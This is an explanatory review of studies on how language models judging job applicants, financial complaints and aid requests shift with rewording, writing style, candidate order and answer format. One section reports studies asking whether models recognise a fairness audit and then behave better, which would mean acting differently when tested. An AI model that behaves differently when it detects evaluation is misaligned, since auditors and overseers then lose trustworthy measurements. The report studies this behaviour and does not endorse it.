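The employer or bank writes the instructions a model reads, and the applicant writes the application. Rewording the instructions affects every applicant, so it can shift the acceptance rate or even reverse which group the model favours. Rewording an application affects only the person who sent it, but vocabulary, grammar and politeness vary with age, education and social class, so a model that responds to them can favour one group over another without seeing a name.

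### Rewording the request

Much of the evidence comes from test questions with known answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes to a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For their own experiment, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase whole questions about facts and mathematics from four benchmarks. They discarded any paraphrase that stayed too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of its meaning. People then compared about 1,250 pairs and confirmed that both questions asked for the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Thirteen models answered every version with deliberate randomness switched off.

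Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points, but the answers to individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 was right 52.3% of the time with the original wording and 52.7% of the time when scored by its most frequent result across all versions of each question. Yet those two results differed for 16.5% of questions, and 31% of questions had at least two different results (right, wrong or no attempt) across their versions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, as they also do in a gap between group averages.

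All 13 models scored lower on average on paraphrased school maths problems than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The originals may have been in the models' training data, or some paraphrases may have lost a detail despite the checks. An answer key shows which version of a maths problem a model got wrong, but judgments of job applicants seldom have one.

A change in the request could also reverse a gap between groups, which is the more worrying possibility when models judge people. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application. The prompt did not state the outcome, so the model had to choose one. The researchers made 820 templates by combining five phrasings of the request, 41 job descriptions and four levels of detail about the applicant's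 qualifications. They filled these with 300 first names and collected more than 2 million emails. The table gives the acceptance rates for Llama2-13b.

| What the prompt stated | White men | Black women | Hispanic men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about qualifications | 30.6% | 34.8% | 29.2% |
| "Highly qualified" | 61.8% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| "Somewhat qualified" | 37.1% | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| "Not qualified" | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

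Black women were ahead of White men by 4.2 points when the prompt left out qualifications, but White men were ahead by 4.0 points when it described everyone as "somewhat qualified". The acceptance rate should change with the qualifications described, but there is no good reason for the order of the groups to change too. If two auditors had each tried only one template, they could have drawn opposite conclusions. Hispanic men, however, did badly in every row.

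These results don't isolate the effect of phrasing, because An and colleagues averaged the results across the five phrasings. The models are also old, and the prompts contained no résumé. The researchers acknowledge that an employer is unlikely to hire people this way.

Newer models gave steadier verdicts in a small test reported in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). Madur wrote ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each and gave them to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered every dilemma three times with "thinking" on, so that it reasoned before giving a verdict, and three times with thinking off or at its lowest setting. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten dilemmas.

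Ten pairs are too few to show that a model is stable. A model that changes its verdict on one pair in five would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten. The dilemmas may also have been easy, since all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios in Madur's full set, and rewording probably matters more in borderline cases. Claude and DeepSeek passed all ten pairs without thinking and nine with it, so thinking brought no visible gain in stability here. It may have helped when Madur changed who the people in a dilemma were. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten such dilemmas without thinking and in one with it, but ten dilemmas are again too few to be sure.

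### The same complaint in 36 styles

Linguists use the matched-guise technique, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960, to study how people judge a speaker's manner separately from the message. The content stays the same and only the way of expressing it changes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used this technique to test how language models handle complaints about banks and other financial firms.

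The complaints came from a public database kept by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban or rural), two levels of education and three social classes. The models were instructed to preserve every fact. Priest explored the effects on 2,000 complaints, wrote down his hypotheses, and then tested them once on 72,000 rewritten versions of 1,000 new complaints.

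Three systems decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy such as a corrected record, or money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites and returned a single label. Jev, a commercial model, judged both sets and returned a probability for each outcome. Priest converted these probabilities into decisions using a cut-off that made Jev award money as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

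| System | Versions awarded money | Flip rate between two versions | Complaints with mixed decisions across the 36 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

Complaints in styles associated with older, college-educated or higher-class writers received slightly more generous remedies. Sounding urban or rural made no detectable difference. The largest gap in the rate of monetary awards was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o-mini's awards for college-educated and high-school styles. Because that model seldom awards money, this gap amounts to about 5% fewer awards for the high-school style. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low social class, or about 8% fewer awards for the lower-class style.

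Most complaints get no money in any style, which keeps the flip rates low, so it is more informative to start from the complaints that succeed. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate is 3.8%, so the chance that the first of two versions wins money and the second does not is half that, or 1.9%. Divide this by the 8.6% of versions that win money, and the result is 22%. That is how often the model would refuse money for a randomly chosen version of a complaint after awarding it for another version. For GPT-5-mini the figure is about 28%.

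### How much of the variation is social

A flip between two styles may have nothing to do with age or class, because any two rewrites also differ in accidental ways. To separate the effects of age and class from those of accidental differences, Priest examined how Jev's probability of a monetary award varied within each complaint. Each complaint had 432 scores, one for every combination of 36 styles, two rewriting models and the six possible orders of the three outcomes in Jev's question.

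He counted an effect as social only if it appeared in both models' rewrites. If the older-sounding version of a complaint scores higher whether GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini wrote it, the style is probably responsible, but if only one model's version scores higher, the cause may be a stray phrase in that rewrite. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance, which is the average squared deviation from the complaint's own mean.

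| Source of variation within a complaint | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Social style, consistent across both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| The particular rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the outcomes and run-to-run variation | 12% |

The 39% may also include some social effects. If GPT-5-mini wrote convincingly in a working-class style and GPT-4o-mini did not, any resulting penalty would be counted in that figure. The breakdown also covers only Jev, and Priest added it after seeing the main results.

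A simpler comparison points the same way. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

so a distance of 0.09 means that nine percentage points of probability have moved from some outcomes to others. When Jev scored the same text twice, the average distance was 0.021. Reversing the order of the outcomes gave 0.058. Two rewrites in the same social style, one from each model, were 0.091 apart, and two rewrites in different social styles were 0.092 apart. Changing the writer's apparent age, education or class added almost nothing to the effect of rewording.

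The choice of rewriting model affected Jev's output more than the social style did. Jev gave money the highest probability for 6.6% of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites and 7.9% of GPT-5-mini's rewrites of the same 1,000 complaints. This 1.3-point difference is larger than any of the social gaps. Many people now ask a chatbot to polish a complaint or a cover letter, so their choice of chatbot could affect the result, though Priest did not test this with real writers.

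The small social gaps seem to come mainly from how the texts were written. Jev rated every text on 19 attributes, which Priest sorted into delivery (such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness), organisation, and content. Delivery accounted for roughly four to seven times as much of GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps as content did, and organisation accounted for nearly as much as delivery. These attributes tend to occur together, so the correlations can't show which one the model responded to. GPT-4o-mini evidently did not need to identify the writer's group for its decisions to differ by style. When asked to guess, it labelled 96% of the texts "young" and 92% "college".

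### Checks on the facts

Small style effects would be unsurprising if a model's decisions barely depended on the complaint, so Priest changed the facts in 200 complaints as a positive control. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the writer a specific sum. Another made the problem the writer's own fault. Decisions were scored 0 for no action, 1 for a non-monetary remedy and 2 for money. The first edit raised GPT-4o-mini's average score by 1.17 and the second lowered it by 0.41, a span of 1.58, or 49 times the model's largest social gap. The ratio was 75 for Jev and 387 for GPT-5-mini.

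These ratios compare one average with another, so they don't measure how stable individual judgments are. GPT-5-mini has by far the best ratio because its social gaps were close to zero, but it also has the highest flip rate. The edits that weakened the complaints also made them sound less confident and less coherent, so they changed more than the facts.

The rewriting models may also have changed facts by accident, which would justify some of the flips. Priest had two other models compare all 36 versions of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of versions, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11.7%. Both had caught nearly all of the deliberate edits, but only 1.8% of versions were flagged by both, so the true rate of accidental changes is uncertain.

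Changed facts do not seem to explain most of the instability. After Priest removed every version that either model had flagged or whose dollar amounts did not match, the flip rate for these complaints fell from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. With only 40 complaints, though, the data for Jev are also compatible with its flip rate falling by nearly half.

### Rewriting everything in one style

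If delivery causes the social gaps, a bank could try to remove them by having a model rewrite every complaint in the same plain, polite style before the decision. Priest tested this correction on 500 complaints in all 36 styles, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them. GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002 on the three-step scale, and its class gap fell 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. The model remained just as responsive to the facts, but its decisions on individual complaints did not become detectably more stable.

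Both results can be true because they concern different parts of a score. Write the score of complaint i in style j as

yᵢⱼ = mᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where m is the merit of the complaint, s the advantage of the style and e the effect of the particular wording. Over many complaints the wording effects cancel, so the gap between styles j and k is sⱼ − sₖ. For a single complaint, the difference between two versions is (sⱼ − sₖ) + (eᵢⱼ − eᵢₖ), and the second bracket is usually much the larger. Rewriting everything in one style makes the values of s nearly equal, but it replaces each e with a new one of about the same size. The 36 versions do not turn into one text. Of the 55,800 standardised texts that Priest produced, only 799 were word-for-word copies of another.

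The reductions of 94% and 87% probably overstate what complainants would gain. In actual monetary awards, the education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 points, and the class gap only from 0.80 to 0.42. Priest repeated the decisions for 100 of the complaints on a single day, but that sample was too small to confirm the improvement. With Jev as the judge, the same correction reversed two gaps. Older and college-educated styles had been slightly ahead and fell behind by a similar amount. This may be partly because the rewriter removed most of the differences in grammar and formality but left much of the difference in vocabulary.

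Averaging is a more direct way to reduce the effect of wording. Priest had each version rewritten in three styles (plain, formal and simple), got a decision on each and averaged the three. If the three wording effects were independent, their average would typically be about 42% smaller than a single one, since 1/√3 is 0.58. The spread of scores fell by only 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev, probably because all three rewrites started from the same text and kept some of its incidental wording.

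Even that improvement had little effect on the decisions complainants received. With a majority vote across the three styles, the flip rate for monetary decisions fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. Averaging makes a score less variable, but a complaint near the cut-off can still fall on either side of it. A bank would pay for three rewrites and three decisions per complaint to prevent about one flip in eight with GPT-4o-mini. Neither correction changes the judging model, whereas training on paraphrases would.

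### Typos, line breaks and names from the same group

Résumé rankings are similarly unstable when the change has no social meaning. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four text-embedding models, the type Wilson and Caliskan used to match résumés with job descriptions. It measured exclusion, the share of the best-matching résumés that drop out of the top group after a change. If two of the top five fall below fifth place, exclusion is 40%.

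When Seshadri and colleagues changed the names on résumés to suggest a different race or gender, an average of 46% of the résumés fell out of the top five. Nearly as many fell out when the new name came from the same group, for example when one White woman's name replaced another that was about equally common. Most of the exclusions therefore resulted from any change of name rather than from the change in race or gender, so the 46% figure alone is not strong evidence of discrimination.

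Typos and spacing also mattered, though usually less than names. The researchers simulated ten typing errors in each résumé and, separately, replaced the line breaks with spaces. The spacing change alone made one model, mistral-embed, drop 73% of its top five candidates. Software that extracts text from a PDF can easily make this change without the applicant knowing. Most of the tests used invented résumés for a limited set of professions, many in technology. These candidates resembled one another, so a tiny change in score could move someone many places. Exclusion was less common with more varied résumés from a public collection.

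A model that is unstable in general can also be biased. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63% of résumés out of the top five, while the reverse change pushed out 28%. If the model were only sensitive to any new name, the two figures should be about the same. An auditor can swap names within a group to estimate how much movement to expect from noise, then compare the two directions of a swap between groups to see whether one group is put at a disadvantage.

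### Résumés that a model wrote

A writing tool can put gendered wording into an application before any judge sees it. Researchers at Bocconi University studied this in *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026. They had registered the project two and a half years earlier as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The researchers then removed direct references to gender. A classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the remaining text 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

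When models then scored the applicants, the average gap between men and women was close to zero overall, but not within particular occupations. According to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School who commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the models gave lower scores to women in occupations with few women and to men in occupations with few men. In the most segregated occupations, the difference in scores was about 2.7%. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

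Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier studies of gender disagreed, since a study's result would depend on which jobs it included. That is plausible, and An and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in 2024, when GPT-3.5 accepted fewer men than women as secretaries within each racial group. The pattern also means an employer should audit a system separately for each occupation it hires for.

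Instructions were a poor way to correct the gap here too. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, an increase many times larger than the original gap. Bot Mutiny reports that more specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the generated résumés, perhaps because they left the model less to invent.

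### Hedging and dialect

Some research on job interviews has found that women use hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps" that soften a statement, slightly more often than men. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared a confident and a hedged answer to each of 100 interview questions for software jobs. They produced the answers with help from GPT-4o and checked by hand that both versions had the same content. Seven models scored simulated interviews of ten questions each and then recommended whether to advance the candidate.

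Every model rated the confident answers higher than the hedged ones. The confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower, and candidates who hedged were also less likely to advance. In a sample of the written explanations, Llama 70B praised the clarity of 8 of 11 confident candidates and none of the 11 who hedged. It credited 7 of the confident candidates with at least basic technical competence but only 2 of those who hedged, although both groups' answers had the same technical content.

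The effect on women would be much smaller than these scores suggest, because the experiment compares answers full of hedges with answers that have none. In the interview study that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. A penalty for hedging would mostly lower the scores of people who hedge a lot, whatever their gender. The models were also smaller than the leading ones of the time.

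Dialect can be a stronger signal of group membership. Priest cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but did not show this prejudice when the prompt stated the speaker's race. A test that only names a group can therefore miss the prejudice. Priest's own experiment did not vary dialect, race or second-language English, so the small gaps he found are not evidence that this prejudice has disappeared. His styles were also based on language models' impressions of how groups write, which may differ from how their members write.

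### When wording is relevant

A penalty for hedging is a fault only if the hedges carry no information. In the experiment they carried none, because the researchers added them to answers whose content was already fixed. In a real interview, a candidate who says "I think this index will speed up the query" may know less than one who says the same thing without "I think", and the employer has a legitimate interest in the difference. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women hedged more than men even at equal levels of confidence and expertise. If so, a judge that treats hedges as signs of ignorance will underrate women somewhat. But hedging could still be a useful sign of uncertainty among candidates of the same gender. Deciding whether the penalty is justified for a particular job would require checking whether candidates who hedge more do worse on a separate test of knowledge.

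Priest had to draw the same line, and he drew it inconsistently. His list of attributes puts the writer's confidence under delivery, which should not affect the remedy. But in the check for changed facts, he told the auditing models to treat certainty as part of the facts, so turning "the bank made an error" into "I think the bank may have made an error" counted as a change. By that rule, many of the hedged and confident interview answers would not be versions of the same answer. Each choice makes some sense, since a timid tone is no reason to refuse a refund, but an admission of doubt about what happened is weaker evidence than a plain assertion.

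A customer who explains an error badly is owed the same refund as one who explains it well, but a muddled explanation makes it harder for the judge to find out what happened. A human complaints handler who can't follow the story can ring the customer and ask. The GPT models in Priest's experiment could note what further information would help, but they had to choose a remedy without it. Some of the disadvantage of a muddled complaint may therefore come from the lack of any way to get answers from the customer, and a more consistent model would not remove that part.

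Wording that should not affect the refund can still matter for other reasons. Priest's plain style made complaints sound calmer, but distress can suggest that a customer is vulnerable, which some regulators expect firms to notice. He recommends using the rewritten text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for any human reviewer.

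## Experiments that change the order of candidates or the form of the question

An employer that asks a model to compare applicants has to list them in some order and ask for some form of answer, such as a score or a ranking. Although neither choice has anything to do with the applicants' merits, an applicant's place in the list can affect the result more than the gender or race that their name suggests. The form of the answer can affect both how biased the model looks and how well it tells strong applicants from weak ones.

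### A preference for a person or for a place

Suppose a model chooses between two applicants, Ana and Ben, 100 times with Ana first and 100 times with Ben first.

| Order in the prompt | Ana chosen | Ben chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 80 | 20 |
| Ben, Ana | 40 | 60 |

An auditor who ran only the top row would think that the model strongly preferred Ana. But moving her from second place to first raises her chance from 40% to 80%, so the *position effect* is 40 points. Averaging the two rows gives each applicant each place equally often, and Ana's share is then 60%. The model does prefer her, though much less than the top row suggests. If p₁ is her chance in first place and p₂ her chance in second place,

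position effect = p₁ − p₂ and Ana's average share = (p₁ + p₂) / 2.

If the model always picks whoever comes first, p₁ is 100%, p₂ is 0% and the average is 50%, which indicates no preference between the two people.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested whether 22 models favoured candidates by gender or by position in the prompt. Each of 700 job descriptions, covering 70 occupations, came with two suitable CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Rozado ran every pair twice, swapping the names between runs so that neither gender had the better qualifications. All 22 models chose women more often than men, in 56.9% of decisions overall. The models also chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. This preference was significant in 21 models, while gemini-2.0-flash-thinking favoured the second candidate.

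These two averages are enough to work out how gender and order combined, provided that women appeared first in half the prompts, as the swapping implies. A woman's chances of winning from first and second place must average 56.9% and differ by 27 points, the gap between 63.5% and 36.5%. Women therefore won 70.4% of the time when they appeared first and 43.4% when they appeared second. So although the models preferred women overall, a man who appeared first beat a woman who appeared second 56.6% of the time.

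Labels had a small effect of their own. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and presented them in both orders, the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. An auditor who always gives one group the letter A could mistake this effect for a preference for that group.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position effects are strongest when the options are close in quality. The CVs in this experiment were closely matched, so the 63.5% figure would probably be lower for a random pair of applicants. Rozado points out, however, that employers often choose between similar finalists.

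The order effect also depends on whether being chosen is good or bad for the person. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) reports a follow-up with 20 models in which the first-listed person was chosen in 57.2% of decisions with a favourable outcome, such as a loan or a university place. There was little or no order effect for layoffs, evictions and other unfavourable outcomes. This is surprising because a model that picks the first person to break a tie should do so for layoffs too, while a model that rates the first person more highly should choose the second person more often for layoffs. Both tendencies may exist and cancel out in the unfavourable cases, but the experiment can't show this.

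### Ties and real distortions

If a model has no preference between two applicants, picking the first is arbitrary but doesn't lead to a worse choice. Order does more harm if it makes the model pass over the applicant it would otherwise prefer. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) shows why these cases are hard to tell apart.

In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model values option a at 5.0 and option b at 5.1, and first place adds 0.2 to either. At temperature 0, the model picks a when a comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b comes first (5.3 against 5.0), so it appears indifferent. Adding random variation, anywhere from −0.4 to +0.4, to the value of the first option makes b win 87.5% of the time from first place and 37.5% from second, or 62.5% on average. Yin and colleagues call this preference for b fragile, because the order effect hides it at temperature 0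 and randomness reveals it. A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0.

One study tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on résumés and on paint colours for a child's room, a choice that doesn't involve gender or race. In each of the 12 combinations of model and quality level for the colours, the model picked the option in the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a significant preference for one colour over another. In one comparison of résumés, the models' answers at temperature 1 favoured one applicant over the other by 1.5 to 1. So at temperature 0, position sometimes distorted the models' preferences instead of only breaking ties.

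*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects more benignly, as the way models express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. It supports this by showing that averaging the two orders better predicted the models' other choices. But averaging should also help if order distorts a fragile preference, so this result doesn't rule that out. Order effects were also rarer in larger models, which fits either explanation.

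The three models Yin and colleagues tested favoured the first option when both options were good and the second when both were weak. When GPT-4o-mini chose among three résumés, it preferred the middle one at three of the four quality levels. An employer therefore can't correct for order by applying a fixed penalty to the first candidate, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the applicants.

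### Who else is on the list

Averaging over candidate orders does not remove the influence of irrelevant candidates. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for jobs such as nurse, where clinical decision-making and patient care were equally important. One candidate for the nursing job had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and another had six and three. They then added a third candidate with two and five years. Because this candidate is worse than the first on both criteria, they should not be hired, and adding them should not affect the choice between the other two.

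Adding a third candidate who was clearly worse than one of the original two made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to choose the one who beat the newcomer. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and human recruiters show it too. It appeared in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4, and warning the models about it did not remove it. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six possible orders of the three candidates, so a candidate's place in the list can't explain the effect. They note that an applicant could exploit it by submitting a second, slightly worse application under another name. Both models are now old, and each candidate was described by only a few numbers, so the effect may be weaker with current models and full résumés.

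### Lukk's explanation for the conflicting audits

Audits differ on which groups models favour, sometimes for the same model. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposes that the form of the question explains these differences. He wrote 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and used names to signal each claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in sets, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in a set. The table compares each group with White claimants.

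| Format | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone (points) | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Ranking in a set (positions) | no effect | −0.044 (n.s.) | −0.067 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant.)

The models favoured all three minorities in the ratings but placed some of them lower in the rankings. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and it is small. Their loss of 0.067 positions equals a drop of one place in about one list out of 15.

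Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In transparent sets, the requests were identical except for the names. In disguised sets, each name came with a different story, and the design balanced names and stories across many sets so that neither group had more pressing needs. The median model divided the money equally in 100% of transparent sets that varied race, but in only 2% of disguised ones. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

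Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random differences add up instead of cancelling. When a model splits the money equally, there are no such differences. The larger gap was also modest compared with the effect of the claimants' circumstances. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose need came from their own choice.

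### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Decisions about charity appeals may differ from decisions about jobs, so Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for Lukk's reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care) in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They invented 12 profiles in each field and presented each profile under 40 names that signalled four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judged the profiles in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four profiles with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for several side experiments.

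Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each against White applicants, and women against men). About two of these tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction. Their main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of about 0.16 either way.

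That margin is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the main test alone settles little. As a positive control, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less, the size of the effects in dispute, from zero.

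They then collected much more data on job rankings and used equivalence testing, a method for showing that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit. Any gap between Black and White applicants was smaller than 0.052 positions, which is less than the 0.067 that Lukk had found for Asian claimants. In lending, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 0.132 positions or more, and in triage only gaps of 0.232 or more, so it could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either field. Even in hiring, the extra data rule out a penalty that large for Black applicants, whereas Lukk reported one for Asian claimants.

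The ratings are closer to Lukk's findings. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage Lukk found. Both differences would be significant without the correction, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that they could reflect a small, consistent preference. A preference in this direction would also match what Gao and colleagues found in most recent chat models.

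When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models Lukk's original aid requests, both effects pointed the same way as in his study, but neither was distinguishable from zero. This hints that something about the requests produced the reversal. The ranking penalty may instead have failed to reappear because models penalise some groups only when they have to rank equally good applicants, and the option of a tie meant they did not have to.

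### Models that recognise the test

Lukk suggested that the models split the money equally because they recognised a test of racial bias and behaved well. As evidence, he noted that they rarely split it equally when the requests differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need, unlike a name, can be a reason to give someone more, so the comparison doesn't show that models treat race as a special case.

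Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison, between sets of four applications that were identical except for the names' race and sets that differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The five models returned a tie in 100% of both kinds of set, and in none of the disguised sets in which the applications differed in quality. So the ties were not a special response to race, and may be the right answer when four applications are equivalent.

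To find out whether the models recognised the audit, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of five possible purposes and once as an open question. The table shows how often the models identified a test of fairness or bias.

| Set of applications | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
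| Identical except for race | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for an irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question apparently prompted the models to suspect a fairness test, since they identified one in 74% of sets that contained no difference in race. Answers to the open question are more credible, and they suggest that models recognise an audit when the applications are nearly identical. But recognition and identical content always occurred together in this experiment, so it can't show which caused the ties. It also measured what a model wrote about a request afterwards, which may not match what influenced the original verdict.

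This is less of a worry for audits that submit one application per request, as most of the name-swap audits did. When asked the open question, the models never described a request with one application as a fairness test.

### An effect of place and a false effect of wording

In the disguised rankings, first-listed candidates gained 0.11 positions, equivalent to moving up one place in about one list out of nine. Each race and quality level appeared equally often in each position, so the gain can't come from stronger applicants being listed first. The position effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest group difference was 0.049. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that the gap between these two figures is too uncertain to show that position mattered more than group. They also tested the position effect in a single check, without the correction they applied to the group differences.

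They also reworded the instructions, and one result almost misled them. Under one paraphrase, Black job applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below White applicants, far more than any other group difference in the study. The gap arose because they had assigned names in a repeating order that lined up with the order of the applications, so some applications received names mostly from one race. Under the original instructions, applications with Black names had averaged 2.96 points and those with White names 3.39, so the Black applicants had weaker applications before the wording changed.

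When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect fell from −0.32 to −0.01. A new experiment that gave each application the same number of names from each group also found no effect. Auditors who test only a sample of the combinations of names and applications can make the same mistake, so they should check that the groups' applications are equally strong.

### Scores against yes-or-no decisions

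The answer format also affects how well a model responds to relevant differences. In the first of their two studies, Roy and colleagues built 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India. The baseline version had exactly the required qualifications, and the others either lacked one or more of these or added one or more preferred qualifications. Fifteen experts checked that the changes made the résumés better or worse as intended. Four open-weight models then judged each résumé 20 times at temperature 0.

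Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. For example, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé for a software engineer an average score of 72.0, the version without three required qualifications 59.5, and the version with three extra qualifications 81.2. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted every version every time. These decisions would look perfectly stable in an invariance test, even though the model shortlisted an applicant who lacked three required qualifications.

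Roy and colleagues also asked whether the models gave different weights to different required qualifications. The models did so in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model when they gave scores, and in 15 when they made yes-or-no decisions. An employer that wants to know how serious a gap is will learn more from a score, but these distinctions don't help an employer that wants to reject anyone who lacks any required qualification.

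A score still needs a cut-off, and the models use the scale differently. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that kept a cut-off of 60 while changing models could change which candidates pass. A checklist of qualifications wasn't a reliable alternative. MiniMax-M3 identified only 26% of the missing required qualifications, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%.

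When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time, though some of the misses may be ties, which the models could also declare. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best in last place. In Rozado's experiment, by contrast, the preference was for first place.

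Roy and colleagues also tried Indian surnames associated with different castes and found no significant difference in average scores between the groups. Individual scores could still differ widely: DeepSeek gave the same weakened résumé for an orthopaedic surgeon 30 points under one name and 70 under another. The researchers picked out these extreme cases afterwards, and other cases went in the opposite direction.

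The answer format can reverse a position effect within one model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its verdict in its own words, but towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Order had little effect on most of the other models in that experiment. A position effect measured in one format may therefore be a poor guide to the effect in another. Priest's study of complaints also suggests this, since the order of the possible outcomes affected the result there.

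### Do thinking models escape the effect?

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, are almost immune to position effects. The researchers used exam questions with four options and moved the correct answer to A, B, C and D in turn. They then measured the difference between a model's accuracy with the correct answer in its best and worst positions. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for models with thinking switched off.

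| Model | Answering at once | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
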